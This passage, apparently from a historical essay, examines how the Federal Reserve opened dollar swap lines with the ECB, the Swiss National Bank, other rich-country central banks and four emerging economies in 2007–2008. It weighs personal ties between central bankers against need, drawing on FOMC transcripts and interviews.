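Bernanke did not ask for a vote on 18 September. He said that the staff had begun this work weeks earlier, when markets were under particular stress, and that conditions now seemed to be improving. He promised to convene the committee before using either tool. Several members welcomed the extra time. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor, agreed that the Fed should not interrupt a recovery, but pointed out that the auctions would also work less well if the Fed waited until markets had deteriorated again. Poole suggested that once markets had calmed, the Fed could hold a trial auction, perhaps every year, so that banks would already understand the system when a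 crisis came.

The vote to create a swap line came 118 days after Bernanke first mentioned one and 79 days after this meeting. The ECB's reluctance can explain the first part of the delay, but by September the ECB was willing to take part in joint auctions and had made a preliminary request for a line. The Fed then chose to wait. Bernanke did not mention this in December when he remarked on the ECB's earlier unwillingness.

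The wait seems to have reflected an honest misjudgement. Sheets recalled in an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability that he and most others had expected the disturbance to be fairly short. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of October 30-31, 2007* opens with Bernanke's farewell to Johnson after 91 meetings. Johnson, who had presented the swap proposal in September, was therefore gone by the time the committee approved it, and Sheets presented the new version in much the same terms.

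In late November the cost of one-month loans jumped because they now ran past the end of the year, when banks like their accounts to look safe. By 6 December, borrowing dollars for the two days around New Year cost about 11 percent. Dudley did not think the trouble would end in January, since market prices implied that longer loans would remain expensive.

### Whose crisis it was

The ECB had its own reasons to be careful about asking for dollars. *How Ben Bernanke Saved Europe's Banks* (The Globalist, 2013), which the journalist Neil Irwin adapted from his book on the crisis, reports that ECB officials feared setting off a worse panic if people understood how many dollars European banks needed. Trichet presented the swap almost as a favour to the Fed that would help it unfreeze American lending. Inside the ECB, officials called their dollar loans "Euro-TAF", as if the loans were a European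 branch of an American program.

The terms of the swap fitted this story. Sheets told his Yale interviewer that the ECB passed on all the interest it collected, rather than keeping a share, because it wanted to seem like a passive agent for the Fed in Europe. But the ECB also bore the risk that borrowers would default, which an agent would not normally do. This was a poor bargain financially, but it let the ECB present the swap as help for the Americans.

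These accounts come from a Fed official and a journalist, and the ECB's view may have been more sincere than they make it sound. The crisis had begun with American mortgages. In December, lending between banks was slightly less strained in euros than in dollars, perhaps partly because the ECB had supplied so much longer-term money. Sheets and colleagues note that the ECB raised its interest rate in July 2008 out of concern about inflation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it secretly expected disaster. Irwin himself thinks Trichet had a point, since European banks had helped fund American home loans by buying mortgage securities.

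The American auctions concealed European banks' need for dollars well. Of the first $40 billion lent through the TAF, Citibank borrowed $10 million and Wachovia $25 million. The New York offices of WestLB, Dresdner, DZ Bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Dexia borrowed $2 billion each, the most any one bank could win in a $20 billion auction. A Fed official later told Irwin that the TAF had "laundered the crisis" by making a European problem look American. This may also explain why the ECB insisted on the auctions. If it had been the only central bank to announce dollar loans, anyone could have guessed which banks were short of dollars.

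The disguise also suited the Fed, because an operation that appeared mainly to help banks in the United States was easier to defend at home. Fisher had worried in September about seeming to rescue Europeans.

### A walk in South Africa

While the ECB's request was still waiting, Donald Kohn and Paul Tucker, the Bank of England's head of markets, talked about joint action on their way to a formal dinner in South Africa. *Bankers’ Trust* describes a long and frank conversation about how central banks could show the world that they were working together while each did what suited its own markets. Tucker, who told Sahasrabuddhe that there is "something about a good walk and talk", came away with the sense that the Fed was keen to act jointly.

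The book places the walk a few weeks before the announcement of 12 December. Kohn may have been referring to the same trip when he said on the 6 December call that he had listened to other central bankers "a couple weeks ago" and learned that the Bank of England had the same trouble with stigma as the Fed.

The conversation helped prepare for official talks between the Fed, the Bank of England and others, and so for a joint announcement. But it had little to do with the ECB's swap line. Tucker could not speak for the ECB, and his own bank was not seeking a line. It planned to contribute loans in pounds. Bernanke described these to the FOMC as unrelated to the Fed's own measures, but it was important that the central banks announce everything together.

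On the call, Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, feared that markets would see new emergency auctions as a sign of panic. Kohn replied that if several central banks acted at once, people would see a problem common to many markets and be less likely to suspect that one or two big American banks were about to fail. This was a real benefit, and the friendship with Tucker probably made joint action easier to arrange. But the Fed was also telling other central banks about its plans through ordinary official contacts, so the Bank of England might have joined in without the walk.

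### The call of 6 December

In the first week of December the Fed told other central banks that it planned to go ahead with the auctions, but only in the United States. Bernanke cited "technical and optical reasons" for dropping the European half. ECB policymakers met on Thursday 6 December, and the ECB replied the same day that it would not take part in the auctions but would like a swap line to supply dollars as part of the wider effort.

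The FOMC's conference call began at 3:45 that afternoon. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked whether the ECB wanted the line even if the Fed held no auctions, and Bernanke said no, the two went together. Several presidents would have preferred a simpler measure, a further cut in the discount rate, but Bernanke told them later in the call that the foreign central banks had explicitly said they would not join in if the Fed did only that. Yellen doubted that the auctions would achieve much, but she supported them partly because she wanted international cooperation. The ECB's condition, which had delayed the swap in the autumn, helped Bernanke win support for the TAF.

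He was modest about what either measure could do, telling the committee, "This may not work. I don't want to oversell it." At the end he said he had promised Trichet an answer and asked for an immediate vote on the ECB's line. The committee approved it by nine votes to one, with Poole against. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, the resolution allowed the ECB to have up to $20 billion outstanding, in drawings of up to $10 billion, for up to 180 days unless the FOMC extended the line.

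The TAF needed a separate decision because only the Board of Governors could change the rules for the discount window. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors* dates the Board's approval of the TAF to 10 December, so the ECB had a swap line for four days before the Fed formally met the condition attached to it.

| | Plan of 18 September | Approved in December |
|---|---|---|
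| American auctions | $20 billion a week, up to $80 billion in total | Up to $20 billion each at first, with two before the end of the year |
| ECB line | $40 billion, drawn at up to $10 billion a week | $20 billion, in drawings of up to $10 billion |
| Swiss line | $20 billion, drawn at up to $5 billion a week | $4 billion, available all at once |
| Length of the lines | Six months | Up to 180 days |

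The two swap lines together had shrunk from $60 billion to $24 billion, although markets were worse than in September, and nobody on the December call asked why. The ECB's two drawings of $10 billion would match the two auctions the Fed planned before the end of the year, so the new limit may simply have covered the most urgent weeks.

### Poole's objection

Johnson and Dudley had pointed to the ECB's large dollar reserves in a September memo to the committee, before Poole raised the point. Sheets answered that the Fed would get earlier notice of the ECB's plans, which satisfied Fisher but not Poole.

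Poole's objection was stronger than the lopsided vote suggests. If the ECB sells $10 billion of US Treasury securities from its reserves and lends the cash to European banks, the banks get $10 billion and private investors hold $10 billion more in Treasury securities. If the Fed instead supplies the $10 billion through a swap, it can hold its interest rate steady by letting $10 billion of its own Treasury bills mature without replacing them. Private investors must then hold those bills, so the banks and investors end up in the same position as if the ECB had sold its securities. The main difference is that the ECB keeps its reserves.

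Sheets and colleagues later replied more fully that if many central banks had sold their reserves in the middle of a crisis, they might have disrupted the Treasury market, and that a country whose reserves are running down can lose investors' confidence. They also quoted Yellen, who argued in 2009 that central banks selling reserves only pass existing dollars around, while the Fed can create new ones. These are good arguments for the much larger lines of late 2008, when the Fed no longer had to withdraw a dollar for every dollar it supplied, but not for the $20 billion of December 2007.

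The reason that did apply in December was Sheets's point about information, which suggests that personal ties had limits. Fed staff evidently thought a formal arrangement would add a good deal. It would have added little if Bernanke's conversations with Trichet had already given the Fed reliable notice of what the ECB meant to do with its dollars.

### The Swiss line and the joint announcement

The Swiss National Bank had shown interest in September, but on 6 December Sheets could say only that it might ask for a smaller line than the ECB's. Bernanke postponed the matter to the regular meeting on 11 December. The committee's minutes, as CNNMoney (2008) reported them, give the amount as $4 billion. The Swiss could draw all of it at once, and the line would last up to 180 days, like the ECB's. Poole dissented again.

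The central banks announced their measures together on Wednesday 12 December. Bernanke had planned the announcement for the morning after the FOMC meeting, so that markets would already know the committee's decision on interest rates and would not confuse it with the new measures. The next day, the *Financial Times* led its front page with the coordination between central banks, which was the effect Kohn and Tucker had talked about in South Africa.

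### Had the leaders already settled it?

ECB officials told Sahasrabuddhe that Bernanke and Trichet had discussed the first swap line in private. In her view, the internal meetings that followed were "essentially pro forma", because the leaders had already given each other their word.

The transcripts support part of this. Bernanke told the FOMC in September that talks with Europe about a swap had taken place "at various times" without the committee's involvement, and said the idea of combining the swap with auctions came from his conversations with Trichet. In December hardly anyone spoke against the swap, and the committee approved it within hours of the ECB's request.

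But the FOMC did not approve the plan Bernanke and Trichet had worked out, which was to hold joint auctions with $40 billion for the ECB. The ECB got $20 billion and held no joint auction. The committee's debate also changed the TAF. In September Rosengren had worried that five shaky banks might take all the money, since each could win up to 20 percent of an auction. The staff cut the maximum to 10 percent, lowered the minimum bid from $50 million to $10 million to help smaller banks, and required more collateral. Fisher, a sceptic in September, said in December that these changes had won him over. The ECB's line depended on the TAF, so the objections of Fed presidents who may never have spoken to Trichet affected when the ECB got its dollars.

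Bernanke's acquaintance with Trichet probably helped most at the beginning and the end. At first it gave them a way to look for an arrangement that would not embarrass the ECB, and in December it allowed a request, a vote and a reply to follow each other quickly. But it did not persuade the ECB to take a swap on its own or convince the FOMC in September that the markets still needed help. Sheets, who was closely involved, told his Yale interviewer that relationships built in Basel and elsewhere were a major reason officials fought the crisis as well as they did. But he also said that the benefit to American markets would have been enough to justify the swap lines, even without any wider concern for the global system.

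The Fed had moved much faster in September 2001, when it approved a larger line for the ECB the day after the attacks. Investment Executive's *Fed ECB move to increase liquidity* reports the Fed's public explanation that the line would help European banks whose American operations had suffered from the recent disturbances. The emergency was obvious, and the European banks were not to blame for it. In 2007 officials disagreed about how serious the trouble was, and a request for dollars might have exposed bad investments. This difference seems to explain the four-month delay better than any lack of trust between Bernanke and Trichet.

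The Swiss line is even harder to trace to a friendship. When Bernanke described the talks to the FOMC, he named Trichet but no one at the Swiss National Bank. The Swiss line followed the ECB's by five days, on nearly the same terms.

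## The Bank of England and the Bank of Japan, September and October 2008

The Bank of England took no dollar line in December 2007 and did not have one until 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers failed. The delay suggests that friendship did not decide who got dollars first, since Mervyn King had known Ben Bernanke since 1984, according to the New Statesman, and had agreed the Bank of England's dollar line in 2001. The delay is also hard to explain by a lack of need, because British banks had one of the largest dollar funding gaps in Europe.

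### King's objection

In September 2007 commercial banks wanted the Bank of England to lend them more money for longer periods, which would have brought down their borrowing costs. King refused in written evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 12 September. He warned that such lending "sows the seeds of a future financial crisis" (O'Donnell 2007, *BOE's King Loath to Aid Market, Cites Moral Hazard*).

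Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose one bank pays extra to borrow for five years, while another borrows the same amount more cheaply, a week at a time. The second bank earns more until the market freezes. If the central bank then lends to it on easy terms, it keeps the extra profit and escapes the cost of its gamble, and the first bank has paid for safety it didn't need. Central Banking's *Injections pose no moral hazard risk* reports that King had made this argument several times since August, though an ECB official disagreed.

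Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers' Trust* gives this view as the reason the Bank of England did not join the ECB in proposing a dollar line. That is plausible, but King was talking about loans in pounds, three months before the Fed opened any line. The book is therefore wrong where it presents the same words as his opinion of the Fed's early swap lines. There seems to be no record that the Fed offered London a line in 2007 or that King turned one down.

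A central bank has to want a swap line, however much the lender trusts its governor. If Sahasrabuddhe is right about King's motive, King's beliefs about banks mattered more in 2007 than his friendship with Bernanke.

King had to make an exception almost at once. On 13 September 2007 the Bank of England announced emergency support for Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, and the next day its depositors withdrew £1 billion. In December the Bank offered loans in pounds as part of the central banks' joint announcement. *King called for global bailout in March 2008*, a news report based on a WikiLeaks document, suggests he wanted large-scale international action six months before Lehman failed.

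Lehman's failure probably weakened what was left of the objection to lending banks dollars. By late September 2008 almost all lending between banks was overnight, and a cautious bank could run short of dollars as easily as a reckless one, so refusing to lend would have punished both.

King stresses the role of personal ties. He told Sahasrabuddhe that the lines of 2007 and 2008 came about much as the 2001 line had, and that a governor who trusts his counterpart "can give the Fed a call". He was often in touch with Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, and the two had informally discussed a British line before September. This contact may well have saved time that month, but it had not produced a line earlier. King later actively supported the arrangement. According to the news agency MNI, he told reporters in December 2011 that he had started the talks that led to another joint action using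 the swap lines.

### The decision of 16 September

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. In New York that day, the federal funds rate opened at between 3 and 3.5 percent and climbed to 6 percent by late morning, although the Fed had already lent $20 billion. The Fed lent another $50 billion around noon, and by the end of the day the rate had dropped to almost zero. The next morning banks in London were paying 6.44 percent to borrow dollars overnight, more than three times the Fed's target of 2 percent.

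William Dudley gave these figures to the FOMC on Tuesday and said the pressure in Europe was "leaking over into our market". As in 2007, European banks' morning bids were making it hard for the Fed to control its interest rate, but the rate was now swinging much more widely.

Before Dudley spoke, Bernanke told the committee that he would ask for authority to open swap lines as needed. He preferred no limit, "so I know I've got my own bazooka here", according to the opening of the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The authority would go to the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, made up of Bernanke, Kohn and Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed. Geithner missed the meeting because he was dealing with the insurer AIG, which was close to collapse.

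The committee agreed unanimously. The Federal Reserve's minutes show that the subcommittee could now enlarge existing lines and open new ones until 30 January 2009. William Poole, who had voted against both of the first lines, was no longer on the committee, and James Bullard attended as president of the St. Louis Fed. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) describes the result as an unlimited ability to exchange dollars for foreign currency. A speaker at the meeting, whom the University of Puget Sound quotes but does not name, asked whether a large fixed amount or an open limit would work better and argued that a crisis calls for "more force than the market thinks is necessary".

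Two of the subcommittee's three members had friends at the Bank of England. Bernanke was friends with King, and Kohn with Paul Tucker. Delegating authority to the subcommittee therefore gave personal ties more room to influence decisions than in 2007, when a sceptical committee could delay them. But three officials with no friends abroad could have used the same powers just as quickly.

### From $67 billion to $620 billion

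At 3 a.m. Washington time on Thursday 18 September, less than two days after the FOMC began its meeting, six central banks jointly announced new measures. The Federal Reserve opened swap lines for the Bank of Japan, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada and raised the limits for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, adding a total of $180 billion (Federal Reserve 2008). On 24 September it opened lines for the central banks of Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark.

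Two days later the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the European central banks would also offer one-week dollar loans, to help banks fund themselves over the end of the quarter. The limits for the ECB and the Swiss National Bank rose by another $13 billion in total at about this time.

| Limits, in billions of dollars | Before Lehman failed | 18 September | Just before 29 September | 29 September | After 14 October |
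|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 55 | 110 | 120 | 240 | No limit |
| Swiss National Bank | 12 | 27 | 30 | 60 | No limit |
| Bank of Japan | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | No limit |
| Bank of England | – | 40 | 40 | 80 | No limit |
| Canada | – | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Australia | – | – | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Sweden | – | – | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Norway | – | – | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Denmark | – | – | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 67 | 247 | 290 | 620 | |

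Before the FOMC approved the $330 billion increase on 29 September, Dudley told its members that all the foreign central banks with swap lines had decided to ask for more, "with some encouragement on our part". The committee doubled the Bank of Japan's limit to $120 billion, although the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* (2008) shows that the bank had not yet confirmed that it wanted a larger line.

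The Fed had itself encouraged the requests, and it raised the limits by a simple formula, doubling them for the four largest borrowers and tripling them for the other five, regardless of who ran the central bank. This does not fit well with the idea that governors got the increases by asking friends at the Fed for favours. But the formula applied only to central banks that already had a line, so it is little evidence of why the Fed had chosen them.

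Dudley did not expect the banks to draw the full amounts. He described the increase as insurance and as a way to convince markets that the big central banks would respond in force. Markets were still strained. The previous Friday, the gap between three-month Libor and the overnight index swap rate had passed two percentage points, even though the Fed had added more than $200 billion to the lines since Lehman failed. Over the weekend, governments had rescued the bank Fortis and nationalized a British mortgage lender.

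Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed, asked what might go wrong for the Fed now that the lines were so large. Bernanke answered that the lines carried no credit risk because the Fed was lending to other central banks. Evans said he did not know many of the foreign banks borrowing the dollars, but supposed that their central banks were careful. Like most of the committee, he had to rely on the institutions. All ten voting members approved the increase. The call had begun at nine, and the Fed was due to announce the increase at ten.

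### Japan's line

Masaaki Shirakawa had been governor of the Bank of Japan for five months when Lehman failed. *Bankers' Trust* reports that Japan sought a swap line after an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night. Shirakawa recalled that the line was working within "a matter of a few days" and that nobody leaked the plan, which he took as a sign of "strong mutual trust among central banks". In Money and Banking's *Interview with Masaaki Shirakawa*, he called the swap lines the most impressive new measure of the crisis and again highlighted the speed and the absence of leaks.

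The secrecy is good evidence of trust, because officials in six central banks knew about the plan, and a leak that Japanese or British banks needed dollars could have frightened those banks' lenders. But Shirakawa was speaking of trust among central banks, which need not mean friendship between governors. He probably knew some of the people involved from his New York posting, but the lines for Canada and Britain appeared in the same announcement as Japan's, so it is hard to see how his own contacts affected the timing.

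The Bank of Japan also had unusual experience of this kind of crisis. Hiroshi Nakaso, who later became its deputy governor, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability about the failure of Yamaichi Securities in November 1997. Yamaichi was one of Japan's four largest securities firms and owned several banks in Europe. One of these banks was running out of cash and another had cash to spare, but a regulator in another country would not let the second help the first. The Bank of Japan ended the standoff by lending to Yamaichi and letting it use the money abroad. The Bank of Japan eventually lost ¥111 billion on the loans.

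Foreign authorities had pressed Japan during its earlier financial troubles not to let them spread. Officials who remembered this could understand what Lehman's failure might do without hearing it from a friend at the Fed. Nakaso worried that such knowledge would disappear as people retired. In his speech *Reinforcing the Last Lines of Defense* (Nakaso, 2018), he urged central banks to preserve their crisis skills as institutional memory.

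### What made September so fast

The Fed took 118 days to approve its first swap line after Bernanke first mentioned the idea, but after Lehman failed it opened three new lines in three days and another four within the following week. The delegation of 16 September probably saved less time than this contrast suggests, because the FOMC could vote quickly once its members agreed that there was an emergency. In December 2007 it had approved the ECB's line within hours of the request, and on 29 September 2008 it approved nine increases in a single morning. The delegation mainly spared the Fed from calling the committee together for each new line and removed the risk that one request would start a long argument.

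The work done in 2007 probably saved more time than personal ties did. By September 2008 the Fed and the ECB had been using their swap contract for nine months, and they had settled how to set the exchange rate, charge interest, hold the foreign currency and divide the risk. The Fed could offer other central banks nearly the same terms. The Bank of England and the Bank of Canada had also agreed dollar swap lines with the Fed in 2001.

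Asking for dollars was also much easier after Lehman failed. In 2007 the ECB feared that a request would expose the weakness of its banks, but by 18 September 2008 everyone knew that dollars were scarce. Six central banks made a joint announcement that day, so no country stood out. Sheets and colleagues recall that the increase from two swap lines to ten caused little debate in the FOMC.

Charlie Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers the best argument that personal ties mattered. He told Sahasrabuddhe that things do eventually "get done", but that in such uncertainty it is hard to start something quickly without personal relationships and trust. Other central bankers told her that leaders made some of the earliest agreements overnight, on their word alone. This is believable for London, where Kohn and King had discussed a line beforehand, but it explains less about the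 four lines of 24 September. The friendships in *Bankers' Trust* mostly link the Fed with London, Frankfurt and Tokyo, yet Australia and the Scandinavian countries received their lines only six days after Britain and Japan. Ties may have made the first calls easier, but the process soon worked about as quickly without such well-documented friendships.

### October: a joint rate cut and lines without limits

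On 8 October the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank each cut their main interest rate by half a percentage point. The Swiss National Bank also cut its rate, while the Bank of Japan endorsed the move but left its own rate unchanged. *Bankers' Trust* describes this as the first coordinated rate cut ever and notes that it made the front pages but did little to calm markets.

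The rate cut was in some ways a more impressive example of coordination than the swap lines, because the central banks had no earlier contract to copy, and several of them had to reach the same decision at the same time and keep it secret. But slightly lower interest rates were little help to a bank that could not find anyone to lend it dollars.

The following week the Fed removed the limits on its four largest lines. On 13 October the Federal Reserve (2008) said that the Bank of England, the ECB and the Swiss National Bank could provide dollars "in quantities sufficient to meet demand". *FOMC authorizes an increase in the size of its temporary reciprocal currency* (2008) announced the same terms for the Bank of Japan a day later. Until then each central bank had auctioned a fixed sum, and banks that bid too low got nothing. Now the central banks could set an interest rate and lend each bank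 as much as it wanted and had collateral for. The Fed kept the right to approve each drawing.

A change in American law had made this practical. In September the Fed still had to withdraw as many dollars from the banking system as it added through the swap lines. The US Treasury was helping by selling about $400 billion of extra bills and leaving the proceeds at the Fed. Dudley warned on 29 September that the Treasury could not do this for long, because Congress limits how much it may borrow.

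In early October Congress allowed the Fed to pay interest on the balances banks keep with it. A bank that earns 1 percent at the Fed has little reason to lend to another bank for less. The Fed could therefore supply far more dollars and still hope to keep overnight rates near its target.

### How much the banks borrowed, and whether it helped

Foreign central banks owed the Fed $62 billion in mid-September 2008 and $500 billion by the end of October. The ECB borrowed $170.9 billion on 15 October, two days after the Fed removed the ECB's limit. When total borrowing peaked at more than $580 billion in mid-December, the ECB owed more than $310 billion and the Bank of Japan more than $125 billion. Both sums exceeded the limits set on 29 September, so those limits would have left banks in the euro area and Japan short of dollars. The Bank of England then owed $50 billion and the Swiss National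 Bank $16 billion, well within their old limits.

Japan borrowed more than twice as much as Britain, although King's friendship with Bernanke was the older and better documented tie. Once the swap lines had no limit, the amounts depended on how many dollars commercial banks wanted.

Borrowing then fell quickly in the first half of 2009. Sheets and colleagues see this as a sign that the lines worked as emergency lending should, and they point to the price, typically one percentage point above the overnight index swap rate. If a bank needs $1 billion for 84 days and private lenders charge two percentage points above that rate, borrowing from its central bank saves it about $2.3 million. If private lenders later charge only half a point above the rate, the central bank's loan costs about $1.2 million more than a private one, so the bank has good reason to repay it and borrow privately. The foreign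 central banks repaid everything with interest.

This pattern is to be expected if the lines helped, but it does not prove that they did, because banks would also have stopped borrowing if markets had recovered for another reason. Sheets also ran the Fed division that worked on the lines, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

Baba and Packer tested the effect more directly by studying the private market for swaps between the dollar and three European currencies. The basis in this market measures the extra cost of getting dollars by way of another currency. After Lehman failed, the basis was larger when American as well as European financial institutions were less creditworthy, which suggests that the dollar shortage had become global. They found that the dollar auctions of the ECB, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of England reduced the strain in this market, as did the Fed's promise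 of unlimited dollars.

A study like this is useful because the timing alone would make the lines look like a failure. The basis passed four percentage points in October, after the Fed had raised the limits to $620 billion. But the effect of removing the limits is hard to isolate because, in the same few days, European governments and the United States promised to put capital into their banks and guarantee some of their debts, which would also have made lenders less nervous. Nakaso later credited the lines' success to their speed and size, and to the signal central banks sent by acting together. If the signal accounted for much of that success, the amounts drawn understate the lines' effect.

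Allen and Moessner (2010) used BIS banking statistics to estimate how short each country's banks were of a given currency, and found that countries with larger shortages were more likely to get a swap line in that currency. The relationship held for dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs. Need can therefore explain a good part of the selection without reference to friendship. It explains the timing less well, since British banks were already short of dollars in December 2007.

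## Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, October 2008

By late October 2008 the Fed had swap lines with nine central banks, all in rich economies. On 28 October the FOMC added New Zealand without discussion. It then debated at length whether to add Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, which the Fed classed as emerging market economies. The Fed had never offered lines to such countries, apart from Mexico, and Sheets and colleagues liken the decision to crossing the Rubicon. Friendships could matter more here because the need for dollars was less clear than in Europe and the Fed was unwilling to give lines to every country that asked.

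### The staff's case

Nathan Sheets proposed a $30 billion swap line for each country and gave three reasons, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008). First, trouble in any of the four could spread to the United States, because Mexico, Brazil and Korea each produced about $1 trillion a year and Singapore was a major financial centre. Second, their policies had been prudent, with low inflation and no large deficits, which suggested that their difficulties came mostly from the rich countries. Third, Sheets thought the dollars would help.

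The last reason was the weakest. Sheets said the four countries could probably get by on their own reserves in most situations, and none had immediate plans to draw. Brazil and Korea were already short of dollars, but Mexico and Singapore wanted the lines mainly as protection in case conditions got worse, especially around the end of the year.

Fed officials had also consulted the US Treasury and the State Department. Bernanke told the committee that he had spoken to both secretaries, Henry Paulson and Condoleezza Rice. There was agreement that these were the right four countries on economic and diplomatic grounds, and that the Fed probably should not add more. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed was uneasy about asking the State Department which countries could have a swap line.

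### Stricter terms than Europe's

According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, each line would expire on 30 April 2009 and every drawing needed approval. The Foreign Currency Subcommittee could approve requests of up to $5 billion at a time. A central bank that drew on its line also had to announce the drawing and explain how it had distributed the dollars.

Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked again how the Fed could lose money. As with the earlier lines, it could do so only if a central bank defaulted after its currency had fallen sharply. But this time the Fed could also take the central bank's other assets at the New York Fed, a protection known as set-off rights. If Brazil drew $5 billion and defaulted after its currency, the real, had lost 40 percent of its value, the Fed would hold reais worth $3 billion and could take the missing $2 billion from the dollars Brazil kept in New York.

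Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed pointed out that a country about to default could withdraw those dollars first. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed suggested lending against the countries' US Treasury securities instead of their currencies, which would have removed that risk. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, feared that demanding such collateral would signal distrust. Bernanke added that the change would require the Fed to renegotiate everything, and he wanted to announce the lines the next day. Sheets admitted that the choice was difficult.

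Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, thought lending to these countries might be even safer than lending to the Europeans. They held large dollar reserves, whereas Europe had let its banks build up huge dollar needs with no plan for a shortage. The four countries still got the stricter terms, partly because the committee worried about how they might use the money. Randall Kroszner, a Fed governor, noted that a country could use its own reserves to prop up its currency and then use the Fed's dollars for the purposes the Fed allowed.

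Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed repeated Poole's objection that countries with large reserves should use them. Investors were eager for Treasury securities, so selling some might even have helped the market. Geithner conceded that he did not fully understand why the countries were reluctant to sell, but Kohn answered that they also held bonds issued by the American mortgage agencies, and large, sudden sales of these could raise the cost of mortgages in the United States.

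### Should they have gone to the IMF?

The day after this debate, the IMF was due to approve the Short-Term Liquidity Facility, a new source of quick loans with few conditions. Members could borrow up to five times their quota (their financial stake in the IMF) for three months. Chey (2012), in *Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines to Emerging*, puts the maximum at $24 billion for Mexico, $23 billion for Brazil, $22 billion for Korea and $7 billion for Singapore. The total was $76 billion, compared with $120 billion from the Fed.

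Plosser wanted countries to try the IMF first, with the Fed perhaps stepping in after they had borrowed all they could. He called the swap lines "a very slippery slope" because countries left out might band together and demand the same treatment, and investors might start to doubt any country just outside the group. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed also expected more requests to follow.

Sheets replied that the IMF could lend at most about $250 billion worldwide. If the Fed offered swap lines to four of the largest potential borrowers, the IMF could use its money for smaller countries, whose needs it was better placed to judge. Bernanke had agreed with Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the head of the IMF, that the two programs complemented each other. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced its lines on 29 October and welcomed the IMF's facility in the same statement.

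The countries' own reluctance was a bigger obstacle to Plosser's plan. The IMF had rescued Korea in 1997, and borrowing from it again could have looked like an admission of failure. *Korea, US Sign $30 Bil. Currency Swap Deal* (Kim, 2008) reports that Kang Man-soo, Korea's finance minister, ruled out using the IMF's new facility because of the bitter memory of that rescue. No country borrowed from the facility, and the IMF abolished it. This supports Bernanke's judgement over Plosser's, although the swap lines had removed four possible borrowers.

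Sheets and colleagues believe the IMF moved so fast because it knew the Fed's lines were coming. They also say the Fed could have compromised by opening the lines but putting the countries under closer IMF supervision while the lines lasted. That would have made the lines less like Europe's, and so less attractive to the countries and less reassuring to investors.

### Guillermo Ortiz's request

Guillermo Ortiz, the longtime governor of the Bank of Mexico, approached Fed officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October, about two weeks before the vote. Several large Mexican companies had bet that the dollar would not rise and were losing heavily. A company that owed $10 million needed 106 million pesos to buy the dollars on 12 September and 134 million on 22 October. Ortiz feared that the losses would undermine confidence in Mexico and lead investors to withdraw their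 money.

Mexico already had a standing swap line of $3 billion under the North American Framework Agreement, the monetary counterpart of the region's trade agreement. Plosser asked why the Fed could not use that line. Sheets said the committee could probably raise its limit to $30 billion, but the staff had designed the new line for the crisis and built in more safeguards. Plosser also noted that foreign banks owned most of Mexico's large banks and could get dollars through their home central banks. Dudley replied that the banks' collateral was not always in the right country.

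The evidence for a friendship with Ortiz comes mainly from interviews. Bernanke had made a point of getting to know him soon after becoming chairman, and former colleagues of Sheets told Sahasrabuddhe that Sheets had a close personal and professional relationship with Ortiz. When she asked why some Fed officials had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of the IMF, one former FOMC official answered, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

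The transcript offers less support. Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, said that Mexico had "a sophisticated central bank and a very good central bank governor". He was praising Ortiz's ability, and he had already mentioned national security and the two countries' economic links. Later in the meeting Fisher asked Sheets what Ortiz's argument for a line was, so he evidently had not heard it from Ortiz.

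Fisher objected to Lacker's proposal to demand Treasury securities as collateral because he thought it would be "an insult", particularly to Mexico, which he saw no reason to treat differently from Canada. *Bankers' Trust* also quotes this remark, but wrongly presents it as being about refusing the four countries a line. The remark shows concern for the countries' pride, but it is not evidence that he felt obliged to give them a line.

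Trust in Ortiz probably mattered more when the Fed judged how Mexico would use the money. Ortiz had told Fed officials that dollar shortages had not yet reached Mexico's banks, and that he would rely on his reserves as his "first, second, and third lines of defense". Sheets and Kohn both passed on his assurances, and nobody at the meeting questioned them. But the Fed did not depend on his word, since it could refuse any request to draw on the swap line.

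### Brazil and Singapore

Fisher had dealt with all four countries as a trade negotiator, and he called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot". The credit-rating agency Moody's still rated Brazil's government debt below investment grade. Fisher supported a swap line for Brazil anyway, because it produced 40 percent of the output of Latin America south of the Yucatán and had made real progress since the presidency of Fernando Henrique Cardoso.

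Henrique Meirelles, the head of Brazil's central bank, had spent much of his career at American financial institutions. A former leader of the same central bank, who was surprised that Brazil got a swap line, told Sahasrabuddhe that Meirelles's connections must have helped him open the conversation. This was a guess, as the former leader had no part in the negotiations. A former Fed staff member who had worked on the lines also could not explain why Brazil got one.

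Singapore's finances were much stronger, and Moody's gave its government the top rating. Its economy was small, but global banks did a lot of dollar business there. Fisher doubted it would ever turn to the IMF, which he said would be "beneath Lee Kuan Yew's dignity". Lee was Singapore's founding prime minister and did not run its central bank, and Fisher was again describing a country's pride rather than a friendship.

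### South Korea's campaign

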